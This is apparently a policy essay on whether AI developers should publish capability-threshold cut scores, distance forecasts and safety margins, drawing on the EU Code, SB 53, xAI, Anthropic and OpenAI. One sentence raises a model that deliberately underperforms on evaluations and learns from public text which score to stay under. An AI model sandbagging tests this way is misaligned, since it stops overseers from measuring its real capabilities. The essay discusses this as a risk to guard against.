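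The European Commission's Code handles dangerous details by giving officials more information than the public. A signatory's report on a model must include all the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. This works only if the Office has people who can judge the material. The experts who led the drafting thought the Office needed many more staff, including a unit to follow technical trends, because forecasting was "nobody's job" there.

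Secrecy is also supposed to prevent training to the test. That is a good reason to hide questions, since a developer could accidentally train a model on them, as OpenAI feared with Astra and ExploitBench, but a weak reason to hide a cut score. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems (2025)* warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. A company already knows its own cut score, so keeping it secret only stops outsiders from noticing if the company does this.

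OpenAI published the cutoff for GPT-Rosalind-6's biology results and the scores under both ways of counting refusals, so a reader can see that the scoring rule decided the result.

Publishing a cut score also carries a risk, because models learn from public text and one that deliberately underperformed could learn which score to stay under. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping some of its tests private.

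### Numbers as commitments

Publishing a number can expose a company to legal liability. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A lawyer could reasonably advise a company to write "sufficiently far" instead of "sixfold", because it would be harder to prove that the company had broken the vaguer promise. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may create liability, but regards this as the kind of accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

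The clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. The timing suggests that xAI dropped them because its own model had already passed them. xAI may instead have decided the thresholds were badly chosen, but then it could have replaced them.

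A promise to halt development gives a company a reason not to publish an estimate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that companies' policies share, a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. If a company that has made this promise forecasts that it will reach a threshold in eight months, it is also forecasting when it might have to stop, and customers and investors would want to know whether the safeguards will be ready by then.

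A forecast isn't a commitment, though, so a company that predicts it will cross a threshold next spring and crosses it this autumn has made a mistake but hasn't broken a promise. The Code states that information about future developments sent to the AI Office "will be understood as subject to change", and that EU confidentiality rules apply to it. These provisions remove much of the legal argument against giving officials an estimate, but they do little for a company deciding whether to publish one.

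### Safeguards that come early

Once a company has applied the safeguards for a threshold, it has little reason to work out how far below the threshold its model was. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI applied them to ChatGPT agent. Both decisions were probably right, and a more exact distance would not have changed them.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the next threshold, for novel weapons, whose safeguards are not yet in place. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses, extended to more kinds of use. If that plan is enough, the company will need to do little when a model reaches the threshold, and the date matters less. But the policy also recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen model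 weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.

Security of that kind takes a long time to build. If the industry column describes what safety requires, the distance to a threshold matters a lot, and a company that treats its current safeguards as sufficient has no schedule for building the harder ones. Early safeguards therefore explain why nobody measured the distance to the lower thresholds, but they don't justify saying nothing about the higher ones.

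### What a yes-or-no answer supports

The best argument for stating only whether a threshold is "ruled out" starts with how unreliable the measurements have been. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same data, and Google's score of zero on its end-to-end challenges was consistent with a wide range of abilities. A company that turned either result into "five months from the threshold" would claim more precision than the tests had, and readers would probably remember the number without the range.

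A yes-or-no answer also fits the decision a company has to make, which is whether to apply the stronger safeguards. "We can't rule it out" is enough reason to apply them. A distance estimate may do harm if it overstates how far away the threshold is. A company that had timed its safeguards by the virology forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would have been years late, whereas testing its models would have shown at once that they already had the capability.

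The same survey also gives a reason to publish a range. The experts named a test and a date, so anyone can see that they were wrong. METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could be checked in the same way, but OpenAI's "in the near future" could not.

Companies also have to make such estimates whether or not they publish them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group, recommends sorting models into risk tiers from before the main training run until after release. Before training there is no model to test, so the first classification has to be a forecast. Anthropic's staff made informal forecasts of test scores under its 2024 policy. Such companies can evidently make a forecast, so the question is whether to share it.

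Even a wide range helps with planning. Suppose a company estimates that its model will reach the next tier in 10 months, with a 10% chance of less than 4 months and a 10% chance of more than 30. If the safeguards take 9 months to build, the company has nearly an even chance of being late even if it starts today. If it knew only that the model was "below the threshold", it might wait until next year to start.

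Outsiders could also check a set of ranges over time. Imagine three companies that each give an 80% range for the date of reaching a threshold in each of three risks. If each range really has an 80% chance of containing the true date, and the estimates are independent, about seven of the nine should contain it, and there is only a 2% chance that four or fewer do. The estimates wouldn't be independent, because a sudden jump in capabilities would make all nine wrong together, so a bad result would be weaker evidence against the ranges than the 2% figure implies. Outsiders would still learn more from it than from nine verdicts of "not reached".

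Publishing a range seems the better policy for timelines. The objections about precision apply to single numbers from a single test, and a company can answer them by giving a wider range and explaining it. The objections are much stronger against publishing a distance in points or uplift, because the company doesn't know where the threshold lies. A company should still use a yes-or-no verdict to decide which safeguards a model gets, and use the range to plan the next ones.

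### Proposals for stated margins

A company that can't estimate the distance can at least say how much room it leaves for error. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, propose several ways to do this in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that err on the side of safety. They concede that estimates of rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

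Under one proposal for handling uncertainty in uplift trials, a developer can check whether the average uplift is below the threshold or, more strictly, whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer should run a larger trial.

Anthropic's trial shows the difference between the two rules. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both averaged below the 2.8x line, so both pass the looser rule. On the narrower reading of the published error ranges, only Sonnet 4 passes the stricter one, which matches the decisions Anthropic made. If Anthropic had published the stricter rule beforehand, readers would have known why Opus 4's 2.53x was too close to the line.

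The rule also gives the trial size needed for a clearer answer. If Opus 4's true uplift were 2.53x, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group, rather than eight to ten, to bring the upper end of the interval below 2.8x. The laboratory trial of novices had fewer people than that, 153 in total, and it took eight weeks. For a model this close to a threshold, applying the safeguards is quicker and probably cheaper than proving that they aren't needed.

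Raman and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold well below expert level, for example halfway to it. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw them or reliably stop users from removing their safeguards. They want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards, and they warn against comparing a new model only with models already on the market, since small increases in risk add up.

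A developer that adopts the halfway rule has to test novices as well as experts, because the halfway point depends on the starting score. On OpenAI's test of fixing published laboratory protocols, the median expert scores 42%, and the agent OpenAI released in February 2025 scored 28%. If the starting score is zero, the halfway point is 21%, and the agent would have passed it five months before OpenAI first applied its High safeguards. But if a novice scored 20%, the halfway point would be 31%, and the agent would have been just below it.

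Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, which would trigger less demanding safeguards. It did not say where it would set them.
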